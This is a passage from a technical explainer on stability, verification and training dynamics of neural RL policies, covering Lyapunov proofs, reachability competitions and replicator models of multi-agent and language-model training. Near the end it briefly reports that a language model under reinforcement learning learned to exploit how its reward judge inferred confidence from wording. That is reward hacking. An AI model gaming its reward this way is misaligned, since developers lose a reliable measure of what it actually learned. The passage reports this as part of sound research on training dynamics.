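$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial x_0} = \sum_{t} \frac{\partial r}{\partial x}(x_t)\; J_{t-1}\cdots J_1 J_0 ,$$

where each $J_t$ is the Jacobian of the closed loop at step $t$. The policy's own derivatives enter every factor, so small differences between them can compound.

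In the earlier example, $x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t$ with $u = -kx$, policies with $k = 0.21$ and $k = 0.19$ choose first actions that differ by only 0.002 when the initial error is 0.1. The first policy multiplies the error by 0.99 at each step and the second by 1.01. After 500 steps, less than 1% of the error remains under the first policy, while under the second it is 145 times as large as it was at the start.

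The policy that fails is also the less sensitive one. Low sensitivity to irrelevant inputs, such as noise in a camera image, is desirable, but a policy that doesn't respond to a tilt can't correct it. Distinguishing a useful reaction from a harmful one therefore requires the physics as well as the policy's derivatives.

One can change the agent's actions and measure the effect on the outcome directly. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add a small random shift to every action and record the total reward. They fit a model with only two variables: a summary of the states and actions during the run, and the total reward. Training favours a summary that responds to the shifts as the full system does. The summary is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable at each time step, so one can plot which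 values at which moments raise or lower the reward.

On the pendulum, this exposed a flaw in each of two trained policies. One was better at swinging up clockwise than counterclockwise, although the task is symmetric. The other often let the pendulum tip over at the top and then brought it back with a full turn. According to the fitted model, more torque in the negative direction would have prevented this. In a simulation of a robot arm playing table tennis, low rewards came from swinging too early. Balls towards the outer edge of the table were also harder to return, and the positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with this.

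Even with random shifts, two variables can summarise only the largest effects. The proof that the summary is unique covers a limited class of systems and assumes that an exact summary exists. Kekić and colleagues note that image inputs may need an extra step, such as separating the picture into objects. *CausalXRL* (2026) takes a related approach and fits causal graphs to 200 recorded episodes from each agent. It presents the graphs as surrogates for the agent's behaviour, not as descriptions of the network's internal computation.

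Sobol indices also become practical again for outcomes, because the inputs can be a few physical quantities instead of pixels. An engineer could vary a pendulum's mass, length and motor strength independently and use the total reward as the output. With $N = 1{,}000$, this takes 5,000 runs, however many pixels the policy receives. A polynomial surrogate can reduce the computation further. If the surrogate's terms are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, each contributes its squared coefficient to the variance. For example, if the reward is a constant plus 3 times a term in the mass and 1 times a term in the length, the indices are 9/10 and 1/10. *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates* (2025) uses this method to calculate how much each uncertain part of a reward contributes to variation in a trained policy's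 actions.

For safety, the more useful output may be whether the run fails. If $Y$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the same formulas attribute the failures to the inputs. Rare failures take many runs to estimate. By a rule of thumb from Monteiro and colleagues, estimating a failure probability of one in 10,000 to within 10% takes about a million random runs. Earlier methods for dividing such failures among correlated inputs typically handled fewer than ten inputs. Monteiro and colleagues' new method is designed for more inputs and needs only a sample of failed runs, but it is intended for engineering simulations, and how well it works for trained policies is an open question.

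These indices require no derivatives, so one can compute them even where chaos makes the return too jagged to differentiate. But they may not be informative there, because if a tiny change in any one input leads to an unrelated outcome, no input explains much by itself and every total index is close to 1.

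## Can stability be proved for a neural policy, and up to what size?

Test runs can estimate how often a policy fails, but they can't rule out failure from an untested state. The computer-assisted proofs of endless pendulum orbits each concerned a single trajectory, which is enough to prove that a policy fails. A proof that a policy succeeds must cover every state in a region. Most such proofs use a Lyapunov function.

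### What a Lyapunov function proves

A Lyapunov function $V$ gives every state a number, much like an energy. Take a closed loop $x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$ with a fixed point $x^*$ and a bounded region $S$ around it. The conditions are

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for every other } x \in S,$$

$$V(F(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x) \quad\text{and}\quad F(x) \in S \quad \text{for every } x \in S,$$

where $V$ is continuous and $\kappa$ is a constant between 0 and 1. After $t$ steps, $V$ is at most $(1-\kappa)^t$ times its starting value, so it shrinks to zero and the state approaches $x^*$. All of $S$ therefore lies inside the basin of attraction. The conditions look only one step ahead, so nobody has to simulate a long run.

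In continuous time, the decrease condition becomes $\nabla V(x)\cdot g(x) < 0$ everywhere except at $x^*$. The region is usually a level set, meaning the states with $V(x) < \rho$ for some number $\rho$. A trajectory cannot leave a level set on which $V$ keeps decreasing.

Near the top, the one-neuron pendulum policy gives the linear loop $\dot\theta = \omega$, $\dot\omega = -3\theta - 4\omega$. Try

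$$V = 7\theta^2 + 2\theta\omega + \omega^2 = 6\theta^2 + (\theta+\omega)^2 .$$

The second form makes clear that $V$ is positive everywhere except at zero. Differentiating along a trajectory gives

$$\dot V = 14\theta\omega + 2\omega^2 + 2(\theta+\omega)(-3\theta-4\omega) = -6(\theta^2+\omega^2),$$

which is negative everywhere except at zero, so the linear loop returns to the top from any state. A stable linear system always has a quadratic function like this, and one can find it by solving a small set of linear equations.

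The real pendulum has $\sin\theta$ and tanh in its equations, so the same $V$ proves stability only in a limited region. In a numerical check, $V$ falls throughout the region $V < 0.34$, which includes every resting tilt up to about 12.6°. The pendulum actually returns to the top from resting tilts up to 15.7°, but this $V$ cannot prove it for the larger angles, so a failed certificate is not evidence of instability.

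### Bounding each neuron with two lines

One route to a certificate replaces each neuron's curve with a pair of straight lines. If the input $z$ of a tanh neuron stays between $-\bar z$ and $\bar z$, its output $w = \tanh z$ lies between the lines $\alpha z$ and $z$, where $\alpha = \tanh(\bar z)/\bar z$. A single quadratic constraint expresses this:

$$(w - \alpha z)(z - w) \ge 0 .$$

The proof then has to work for every output that satisfies the constraint. For the pendulum, $z = 3\theta + \tfrac{2}{3}\omega$. With $\bar z = 0.66$, the output is $az$ for some $a$ between 0.876 and 1. Putting $w = az$ into the derivative of $V$ gives

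$$\dot V = (30-36a)\,\theta^2 + 44(1-a)\,\theta\omega - (8a-2)\,\omega^2 .$$

This is linear in $a$, so we only need to check the two ends of the range, and $\dot V$ is negative at both. The level set $V < 0.32$ stays within $|z| < 0.66$, which proves stability for resting tilts up to 12.3°. Bounding $\sin\theta$ with two lines in the same way gives the same result. With no limit on $z$, the lower line would be flat and the range would include $a = 0$, where the motor is off and no Lyapunov function can exist.

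A larger network has one constraint per neuron. The engineer looks for a quadratic $V$ and multipliers $\mu_i \ge 0$ such that

$$\dot V + \sum_i \mu_i\,(w_i - \alpha_i z_i)(z_i - w_i) < 0$$

for all nonzero combinations of state and neuron outputs. The sum is never negative for outputs the network can produce, so $\dot V$ must be. With linear physics the left side is a quadratic form, and a standard method called semidefinite programming finds $V$ and the multipliers together. Yin, Seiler and Arcak applied this approach to neural controllers in 2021.

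The method's matrix has a row for every state variable and every neuron, so wide networks require a lot of computation. The constraints also allow each neuron to take its worst-case slope independently of the others, although in the real network all neurons respond to the same state. The method can therefore fail to prove that a stable policy is stable.

### Learning the function and hunting for counterexamples

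A second approach makes $V$ a neural network too. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) alternates between a learner and a falsifier. The learner adjusts the policy and $V$ until the conditions hold at a set of sample states. The falsifier then searches the whole region for a state that violates them. Any such state goes into the training set, and the loop repeats until the falsifier finds none.

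The falsifier is dReal, a solver for nonlinear constraints. If dReal reports that no violation exists, that result is a proof, but a violation it reports may be spurious because the solver allows a small numerical error. A spurious violation leads to extra training but does not make the final proof wrong.

Solvers of this kind have to leave a small hole around the fixed point unchecked, because the decrease in $V$ shrinks to zero there and becomes smaller than the numerical error. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) puts the hole's radius at between about 0.0001 and 0.1 for three other tools, and at $10^{-6}$ for its own. A hole of radius 0.1 would hide the flaw in the rippled pendulum policy discussed earlier, which settled about 0.04 radians from the top. The eigenvalues at the fixed point can be used to check what happens inside the hole.

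These methods worked only for small systems. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports that the approach of Chang and colleagues had difficulty with more than two state variables, and that a later method based on a different solver worked with up to four. The later method also seemed to work for a simplified aircraft with six variables, until Yang and colleagues found a mistake in the code. The code was supposed to exclude only states in which all six variables were close to zero, but it excluded every state in which any one of them was, so the formal check missed states it should have covered. After the correction, training no longer succeeded.

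### Dividing the region into boxes

Yang and colleagues use a third method, which divides the region into boxes and bounds the conditions on each one. Their $V$ is positive by construction, either because it is quadratic or because it adds a positive term to the absolute value of a network's output. They choose a large box $B$ and a level $\rho$. For every state $x$ in $B$, the verifier has to show that either $V(x) \ge \rho$, or $V$ falls by at least $\kappa V(x)$ and the next state is still in $B$.

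Earlier methods required $V$ to fall throughout the box, including in states from which the policy could not recover. Under this stricter condition, Yang and colleagues always found counterexamples for their simulated quadrotor.

A one-variable example illustrates how the bounds work. Let $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t - 0.5x_t$ and $V = |x|$. The state obviously shrinks, but suppose that a program bounds the two terms separately. For $x$ between $l$ and $u$, both positive, the smallest decrease it can guarantee is

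$$l - 1.2u + 0.5l = 1.5l - 1.2u ,$$

which is positive only if $u$ is less than $1.25\,l$. Covering the range from 0.01 to 1 takes 21 such intervals, and no finite number reaches zero.

Linear bound propagation loses less information. It tracks each quantity as a linear function of the input, so the two terms combine to $0.7x$ and one interval is enough. A neural network is nonlinear, so linear functions bound it only approximately. When the bounds on a box are too loose, the verifier splits the box in two and bounds each half, a procedure called branch-and-bound. Yang and colleagues use a verifier called α,β-CROWN, which processes many boxes in parallel on graphics processors.

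Stability was certified for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. The policy had two layers of eight neurons, and verification took 1.1 hours. In a harder version, the quadrotor received only six lidar distances and used a second network to estimate its state. This closed loop had eight variables, four for the state and four for the estimation errors, and verification took 8.9 hours.

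In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) reduced these times to 49 seconds and 0.8 hours. Yang and colleagues had trained on individual counterexamples, which does not tighten the verifier's bounds. Shi and colleagues instead trained on boxes and penalised the bound itself, splitting difficult boxes during training. They then gave the verifier these boxes as its starting point; without this step, the eight-variable proof was unfinished after 12 hours. The certified regions also became 16 and 164 times larger.

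Yarbrough and colleagues divide the region into polygonal pieces along the bends of the Lyapunov network $V$. Because $V$ uses rectified linear units, it is exactly linear within each piece, and checking the corners is enough to confirm that it is positive there. Its gradient is also constant within each piece, so to prove that $V$ decreases, the program only has to bound the physics and the policy. They certified a two-link arm whose policy has four layers of 64 neurons, far more than the quadrotor policies have. Checking the finished function took 143 seconds, while two leading general-purpose verifiers timed out after an hour.

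They describe the arm as stable throughout a box of ±22.5° for each joint angle. The conditions they check ensure that $V$ decreases everywhere in the box, but do not ensure that trajectories stay inside it. Convergence is therefore guaranteed only for trajectories that start in the largest level set of $V$ that fits inside the box.

### Proofs over a few seconds

Reachability tools bound the set of states that the system can reach within a fixed time. They start with a set of states and compute a set guaranteed to contain every action the policy could take from them. They then apply the equations of motion to both sets to get a set that contains every possible next state, and repeat this for each control step. If the final set lies inside the target, the policy reaches the target from every starting state. The proof doesn't cover what happens after the last step, so it doesn't establish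 stability.

An annual competition compares these tools on policies in closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, for four tools and 12 tasks. Among physical systems with more than six variables, the largest policy the tools verified has three layers of 64 neurons. It controls a quadrotor with 12 variables and must bring it to a target height within five seconds. CORA verified this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the set of starting states into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six directions.

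The results were almost the same as in 2025. None of the networks has more than about 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, and many were trained to copy another controller. Sasaki and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for only two tasks, robot navigation and spacecraft docking. The docking task remains unsolved, although the spacecraft has just four state variables and linear dynamics. CORA's bounds on the reachable states grew uncontrollably over the 40 steps, even though the simulated runs looked stable.

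The table sets some of the larger recent results beside a pendulum.

| System | State variables | Policy network | What the proof covers | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 4 layers of 8 | convergence from 79% of the box | 2.2 s | Shi and colleagues |
| Two-link arm | 4 | 4 layers of 64 | $V$ falls throughout a ±22.5° box | 53 min, including the search for $V$ | Yarbrough and colleagues |
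| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 2 layers of 8 | convergence from 1% of the box | 49 s | Shi and colleagues |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 2 layers of 8, plus an estimator of the same size | convergence from 0.1% of the box | 0.8 h | Shi and colleagues |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | target height within 5 s | 33 s | Sasaki and colleagues |
| Docking spacecraft | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | nothing for the full starting set | unsolved | Sasaki and colleagues |

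The small percentages are less discouraging than they look, because a region that fills 0.1% of an eight-dimensional box has the same volume as a box 43% as wide in each direction. Yarbrough and colleagues also certified a ten-variable epidemic model in 77 seconds, but that model contains no policy.

### Why size makes proofs harder

Each new variable multiplies the number of boxes, just as it multiplies the number of grid points when mapping a basin by brute force. With 21 intervals per variable, as in the example above, eight variables would need about 38 billion boxes. Branch-and-bound avoids many of these boxes by splitting only where necessary. Even so, after loading the boxes from training, Shi and colleagues' verifier checked 12 boxes for the pendulum with a strong motor, 154 million for the six-variable quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the eight-variable one.

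High dimension also makes training harder. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that the region that can be certified becomes a vanishing share of the training box as the dimension grows, so random samples almost always miss it. For a pole on a cart, which has four variables, the region was already less than 1% of the box. They therefore deliberately choose samples from inside and outside the current estimate of the region.

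The bounds get looser as the network gets deeper, because each layer adds and subtracts quantities that depend on the same state, and each approximation carries into the next. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that simple interval bounds often become useless on large regions. It gets tighter bounds by using limits on the network's second and third derivatives, so it needs fewer boxes but more computation on each.

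In reachability analysis, errors also build up over time. Suppose the true set of states is a square that rotates by 45° at each step. After one step, the smallest upright square that contains it is about 1.41 times as wide. If the program continues with that larger square, the width doubles every two steps and is 33 million times too large after 50, although the true set has not grown. Modern tools limit this effect by using more flexible shapes, but the effect still helps explain why balancing a pole on a cart was hard for most tools in the competition. The policy acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds takes 500 steps. CORA was the only tool to verify the policy, with a starting set reduced to 40% of the original width in each direction.

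A Lyapunov proof avoids this accumulation because it checks only one step ahead, but it has to cover the whole region. A reachability proof needs to cover only the states near the actual trajectories, which helps explain why the competition's tools could handle 12 variables over five seconds while the stability proofs stop at eight variables.

Contacts and images cause a different problem, because all these methods need a formula for the closed loop. Yarbrough and colleagues require one with continuous derivatives, but a foot's velocity changes abruptly when it hits the ground. A short formula gives the distance along each ray of the quadrotor's lidar, but no comparable formula exists for a camera image of a street. Yang and colleagues leave images to future work.

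A Lyapunov function of this kind proves convergence to a fixed point, but some walking policies have chaotic gaits that never converge. For those policies, one could at most try to prove that the robot stays within a set of upright states.

### What the hardness results rule out

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying simple properties of networks with rectified linear units is NP-complete. Verifying here means deciding whether any input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits. Checking a proposed input is quick, but no known method finds one quickly for every network, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

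Yarbrough and colleagues proved a corresponding result for Lyapunov functions. Deciding whether such a network is zero at the fixed point and positive everywhere else in a box is co-NP-complete. Deciding whether it decreases along the trajectories of a given system is also co-NP-complete, even when the equations of motion are quadratic. A correct certificate may therefore have no short proof, although a single state that violates a condition is enough to refute a false one.

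Unless P = NP, these results rule out a method that is fast on every network, but a particular trained policy may still be easy to verify. For the number of linear regions in a random network with eight inputs and 128 neurons, a rough formula quoted by Yarbrough and colleagues gives an estimate on the order of $128^8/8!$, or almost two trillion. Their program took 4.6 seconds on a published lunar lander policy of that size and found only 734 regions within the box of states they examined. Another policy with eight inputs and 512 neurons had 6.4 million regions.

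The undecidability results are stronger but apply to a different question. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues proved in 2001 that global asymptotic stability is undecidable for saturated linear systems,

$$x_{t+1} = \sigma(Ax_t),$$

where $\sigma$ cuts off every entry below −1 or above 1. No program can take any such matrix $A$ and always answer correctly, in finite time, whether the system is stable from every starting state. The same is true of continuous piecewise linear systems with three variables (each piece may include a constant). A companion paper, *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems*, proves it for two variables if the system may also jump between pieces.

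Small recurrent networks fall into these classes. A saturated linear system is a recurrent network whose neurons have a clipped linear response, and a network of rectified linear units can represent any continuous piecewise linear rule in three variables. The difficulty therefore does not come from the size of deep policies. There is also no computable formula that bounds the size of the checkable certificate needed for every stable system of this kind. If there were, a program could decide whether a system is stable by searching all certificates up to that size.

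Many useful questions remain decidable. Eigenvalues still determine stability near a fixed point, except in borderline cases. For a piecewise linear system with rational coefficients, a program can always check a given piecewise linear $V$ on a bounded region, or determine whether the system can reach a given polygonal set within 50 steps. A proof for one system remains valid despite the undecidability results, which only mean that when a search for a certificate keeps failing, it may be impossible to know whether to continue.

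### Proofs about models, and policies trained for proof

A stability proof covers the equations given to the verifier, which may differ from the real machine. In one task, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the quadrotor's physics with a small network trained to approximate it, to make verification easier. A successful proof then shows that the policy stabilises the approximation. Similarly, a proof about the linear models fitted to the walking robot Cassie would not establish that Cassie stays upright.

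Small differences in how the task is modelled can reverse the result. On the ARCH-COMP pendulum task, three tools modelled the policy as updating its torque every 0.05 seconds and proved that it meets its target. The fourth, immrax, modelled the updates as continuous and found a starting state from which the same policy fails.

One can include the model's error in the proof. If the true equations differ from the model by at most $e$ in every state, then

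$$\dot V_{\text{true}} \le \dot V_{\text{model}} + \|\nabla V\|\,e ,$$

so $V$ still falls wherever the model's decrease is larger than the last term. In the linear pendulum example, an unknown angular acceleration of up to 0.1 radians per second squared changes $\dot V$ by at most $0.2\,|\theta+\omega|$. $V$ therefore still falls wherever $\sqrt{\theta^2+\omega^2}$ is above about 0.047. The pendulum returns to a small neighbourhood of the top, though not necessarily to the top itself. Zhou, Quartz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, use rigorous error estimates in this way for systems whose equations they learn from data. They worked with two variables, and a reliable error bound for a whole robot would be much harder to obtain.

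The training method strongly affects whether a proof is possible. In the ARCH-COMP navigation task, one policy learned from individual states and another, with the same architecture, learned from sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second. Careful network design also helps. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks that are positive by construction, so there are fewer conditions to check, but the paper leaves larger systems to future work.

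Training for verifiability could therefore make it possible to prove stability for larger policies, but the gains so far are modest compared with the extra computation that more variables require. Shi and colleagues made the eight-variable proof 11 times faster. Adding one more variable would more than cancel that speedup if it multiplied the number of boxes by 21.

It also produces a new policy, which doesn't help someone who already has a deep network trained only for reward. The quadrotor policies were trained together with their Lyapunov functions, and the arm's policy came from a method designed to make trajectories converge. The docking policy came from reinforcement learning, and the tools could not verify it for the full set of starting states. JuliaReach succeeded when the range of starting velocities was halved, so a partial guarantee may be possible for such policies when a full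 one is not.

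## Do small models predict how deep agents learn?

A proof of stability concerns a policy whose weights no longer change. During training, the weights themselves are the state of a dynamical system, and each update is one step. For two agents that learn side by side, Rudd-Jones and colleagues use a system that in simplified form is

$$\theta^1_{h+1} = g^1(\theta^1_h, \theta^2_h) + \nu_h, \qquad \theta^2_{h+1} = g^2(\theta^2_h, \theta^1_h) + \nu_h .$$

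Here $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ are the two agents' weights, $h$ counts the updates, and $\nu$ stands for everything random, such as exploration and the choice of training data. A fixed point is a pair of weight settings that further training leaves alone. (Redman's eigenvalues, which on one task moved before the reward did, came from recordings of the agents' behaviour and not from their weights.)

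A deep agent has too many weights to analyze by hand, so theorists replace them with a few probabilities, such as how often the agent chooses each action, and study how training changes these probabilities.

### Replicator dynamics

The best-known model of this kind comes from evolutionary game theory. Let $u_i$ be the share of a population that uses strategy $i$, $w_i$ the payoff of that strategy and $\bar w$ the average payoff. Replicator dynamics is the rule

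$$\dot u_i = u_i\,\big[w_i(u) - \bar w(u)\big],$$

so a strategy spreads while it does better than average. The same equation can describe a single learner if $u_i$ is the probability of choosing action $i$. In 1997, Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved that one simple learning rule follows it exactly as the size of each learning step shrinks to zero.

With two actions, one number describes each player. If player 1 chooses the first action with probability $x$, the equation becomes

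$$\dot x = x(1-x)\,(w_1 - w_2).$$

In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they differ, and player 2's payoff is the opposite. If player 2 shows heads with probability $y$, heads earns player 1 an average of $2y - 1$ and tails earns $1 - 2y$. Doing the same for player 2 gives

$$\dot x = x(1-x)(4y-2), \qquad \dot y = -y(1-y)(4x-2).$$

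Both rates are zero at $x = y = \tfrac12$, where each player chooses at random. The Jacobian there is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues are $\pm i$. With a real part of zero, a small disturbance neither grows nor shrinks, and the two probabilities chase each other round the fixed point. In general, linearising can't settle stability in this borderline case. Here one can settle it directly, because the product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ stays constant along every trajectory, which forces the orbits to close. They are not limit cycles, since a disturbance moves the players onto a neighbouring orbit and they stay there.

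Small details that the model leaves out can therefore determine what happens. If the players learn in steps of size $s$ instead of continuously, each step near the fixed point multiplies their distance from it by $\sqrt{1+s^2}$. With $s = 0.1$, one turn around the fixed point takes 63 steps and makes the cycle 37% wider. With $s = 0.01$, one turn makes it only 3% wider.

Exploration has the opposite effect. Under Boltzmann exploration, an agent is more likely to choose actions it values more highly, and a temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. The standard model of Q-learning with this exploration adds a term to the replicator equation that pulls the probabilities towards one half. The eigenvalues become $-\tau \pm i$, so the cycle dies out at any positive temperature.

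In other games, the replicator predictions are less sensitive to changes in the learning rule. In the version of Stag Hunt that Rudd-Jones and colleagues use, two players earn 4 points each if both hunt a stag, 3 each if both hunt a hare, and nothing otherwise. Hunting the stag earns more on average if the other player does so with a probability above $3/7$, or about 43%. Two players who start with the same probability will both end up hunting stags if it is above this threshold, and hares if it is below. A modest change to the learning rule would leave both outcomes stable.

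### Deep agents in small games

Rudd-Jones and colleagues compared this theory with real learning algorithms in four two-player games: Matching Pennies, Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. (The paper's payoff matrix for this game seems to swap the labels for cooperation and defection.) In Chicken, each player wants the other to give way. The researchers also used Simple Spread, a larger task in which three agents must each cover a different landmark without colliding.

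The experiments used three algorithms. Tabular Q-learning keeps a table of each action's estimated value. Policy gradient adjusts the action probabilities directly. In independent deep Q-networks (IDQN), each agent trains its own neural network to estimate action values and treats the other agents as part of the environment.

With small enough learning rates, tabular Q-learning and policy gradient approximately followed the replicator equation. Deep networks followed it only partly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with Boltzmann exploration mostly ended near mutual defection, as the theory predicts. In Matching Pennies their cycles grew wider, and in Chicken they drifted towards defection. Rudd-Jones and colleagues attribute this to the extra randomness of networks and their updates. Large learning steps could also have contributed in Matching Pennies, since they widen the cycle even without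 randomness.

The outcome also depended on how the agents explored. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, an agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one at random. Deep agents that explored this way settled at one of two fixed points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas replicator dynamics has only one stable outcome in that game.

### Measuring a training run

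Nobody can draw the phase portrait of three deep networks, so Rudd-Jones and colleagues rely on measurements that work in any number of dimensions.

A recurrence plot has time on both axes and marks the point $(i, j)$ whenever the system's states at updates $i$ and $j$ are closer than some tolerance. If training repeats itself every 100 updates, the marks form diagonal lines 100 updates apart, while pure noise gives scattered dots. Matching Pennies produced regularly spaced diagonals, and Simple Spread produced one broad band with blurred edges. Because the tolerance is set so that a fixed share of points is marked (8%, for example), an agent that barely moves gets as many marks as one that swings widely, so the plot shows the pattern of the motion but not its size.

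The correlation dimension $D_2$ comes from counting pairs of states. Let $C(r)$ be the fraction of pairs that lie within a distance $r$ of each other. For small $r$, it grows like

$$C(r) \sim r^{D_2}.$$

If the states lie along a loop, doubling $r$ doubles the number of pairs, so $D_2 = 1$. If they fill a flat region, doubling $r$ quadruples it, so $D_2 = 2$. For a single point $D_2$ is 0, and for a chaotic attractor it is typically not a whole number.

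They estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent from recorded training runs. For each state, they found the most similar state at a quite different time and measured how quickly the two separated afterwards. The table gives averages for IDQN over eight random seeds, alongside the outcome replicator dynamics predicts.

| Task | Replicator prediction | Size of fluctuations | Largest exponent | $D_2$ |
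|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | both defect | 0.102 | about 0 | 0.438 |
| Matching Pennies | endless cycle | 2.351 | 0.039 | 1.154 |
| Stag Hunt | both stag or both hare | 0.553 | about 0 | 0.628 |
| Chicken | one player gives way | 0.118 | about 0 | 0.760 |
| Simple Spread | – | 0.956 | about 0 | 0.441 |

The fluctuations fit the theory best. They are by far the largest in Matching Pennies, the only game in which replicator dynamics never settles. (The measure is the Frobenius norm of the covariance matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.)

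The other two columns are harder to interpret. The paper's text gives the dimension for the Prisoner's Dilemma as close to 0, which indicates a fixed point, but its table gives 0.438. Simple Spread has almost the same value, 0.441, which the paper cites as evidence of a cycle sustained by noise. In Matching Pennies, both the exponent and the dimension meet the paper's own criteria for chaos, yet it describes the motion as cycling.

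Noise may explain much of this. Two similar states drift apart if they receive different random updates, which gives a positive exponent without any chaos. The method also has trouble detecting a stable fixed point. The agents have already settled when the measurement starts, so only noise separates one state from another. Their distance then stays about the same on average, and the estimated exponent is near zero even though a disturbance would die out. Noise can also inflate the estimated dimension by turning a fixed point into a small cloud. At distances smaller than the cloud, the states seem to fill the space, and $D_2$ can be well above 0.

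It would help to add random updates as large as the noise to the replicator equation and check whether the same measurements also give about 0.04 and 1.15 for Matching Pennies. If they do, the deep networks add little to the small model apart from noise.

### Discounting and exploration

Rudd-Jones and colleagues also varied IDQN's discount rate $\gamma$ in Matching Pennies. The replicator equation for these games doesn't contain $\gamma$, because an action has no consequences in later rounds to discount. The small model therefore predicts no effect, but the cycling measured in the deep agents weakened as $\gamma$ approached 1.

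The other setting was the final value of $\varepsilon$, which decayed from 0.9 and determined how much exploration remained late in training. With a final value of zero, the agents converged to a fixed point. Small positive values produced cycles, and larger ones made the motion less regular.

The model of Boltzmann exploration predicts the reverse at low exploration rates, where a little more exploration should damp the cycle. The two kinds of exploration differ, so this isn't a direct contradiction, but someone who used the small model to choose $\varepsilon$ could easily change it in the wrong direction. The fixed point also isn't necessarily good play, because the only equilibrium of Matching Pennies is for both players to choose at random, and an agent without exploration always takes the action it values most.

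Recurrence plots of single runs don't fully agree with the sweeps. With a final $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, the cycle was clearest at $\gamma = 0.99$ and noisier at $\gamma = 0.5$, although raising $\gamma$ was supposed to suppress cycling. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the plots showed what the paper calls the beginnings of chaos at $\gamma = 0.99$ and almost pure noise at $\gamma = 0.5$.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates come from finite runs and may depend on how much of the start of each run they discard and how they project the data. They also expect the computation to become difficult with many agents, and they do not guarantee that a given algorithm leads to a given kind of attractor. To make training settle, they suggest rewarding agents for a negative exponent and a low dimension, but they have not tried this. Given how noise affects both measures, such a reward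 might mostly teach agents to explore less.

### One equation for a language model

Researchers have also used replicator-like equations to model the training of large language models. Beam, a language model with about 501 billion parameters, was trained first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model of the reinforcement learning stage that tracks, for each behaviour, the fraction $p$ of answers that show it.

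The training algorithm has the model answer each task several times. It scores every answer by its advantage, meaning how far its reward lies above the group's average, in standard deviations. Suppose that answers with a certain behaviour earn $g$ standard deviations more than the others. Their average advantage is then $(1-p)g$, and that of the other answers is $-pg$. Each kind of answer gains weight in proportion to its frequency times its advantage, so the log odds $L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ change at the rate

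$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2c\,g\,p(1-p),$$

where $c$ is a constant of the training recipe. Behaviours with a positive $g$ spread, those with a negative $g$ shrink, and those with $g$ near zero stay as common as they were.

This differs from ordinary replicator dynamics, in which a constant payoff advantage raises $L$ at a constant rate. The extra factor $p(1-p)$ makes rare behaviours spread very slowly. If $2cg = 0.1$ per batch, a behaviour that starts at 10% reaches 50% after about 130 batches. One that starts at 1% needs about 1,080, and one that starts at 0.1% needs about 10,000. Under the ordinary equation at the same rate, they would need 22, 46 and 69 batches. By the same calculation, removing the last traces of an unwanted behaviour also takes a long time.

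Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies the same dependence on the starting point, which it describes as "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Beam's developers encountered it when they wanted the model to admit that it didn't know an answer. The initial model rarely did so, which left almost nothing to reinforce, so they first trained it on examples, two thirds of them abstentions, and then used reinforcement learning.

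To make forecasts, Reflection AI measured $p$ and $g$ before training from a few dozen groups of answers and fitted $c$ once, on a single completed run. In a related equation, the average reward rises in proportion to the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Across 318 runs, this equation's predictions of the gain in each part of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler predictor, the initial model's best result in several attempts.

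The behaviour equation therefore accounts for about 62% of the variance in the gains, against 21% for the simpler predictor. That is impressive for a model with one fitted constant, though doubling every forecast would leave the correlation unchanged. The equation also predicted whether a misbehaviour would spread or shrink under different reward functions. Reflection AI used such forecasts to change the rewards and reduce habits like unnecessary formatting.

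Someone had already noticed these habits and could measure them before training started. The same project also had surprises that the equation doesn't cover. Beam's developers at first gave correct answers a higher reward when they were confident, and the model learned to exploit how the judge inferred confidence from wording. They also trained the model on tasks that required it to ask users for missing details, and it began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations.

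The unnecessary questions spread because training on one kind of task changed behaviour on another. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) includes such effects in its equation. In simplified form, the probability $\pi_i$ of an answer changes by

$$\Delta\pi_i = \eta\,\pi_i\,f_i + \xi_i ,$$

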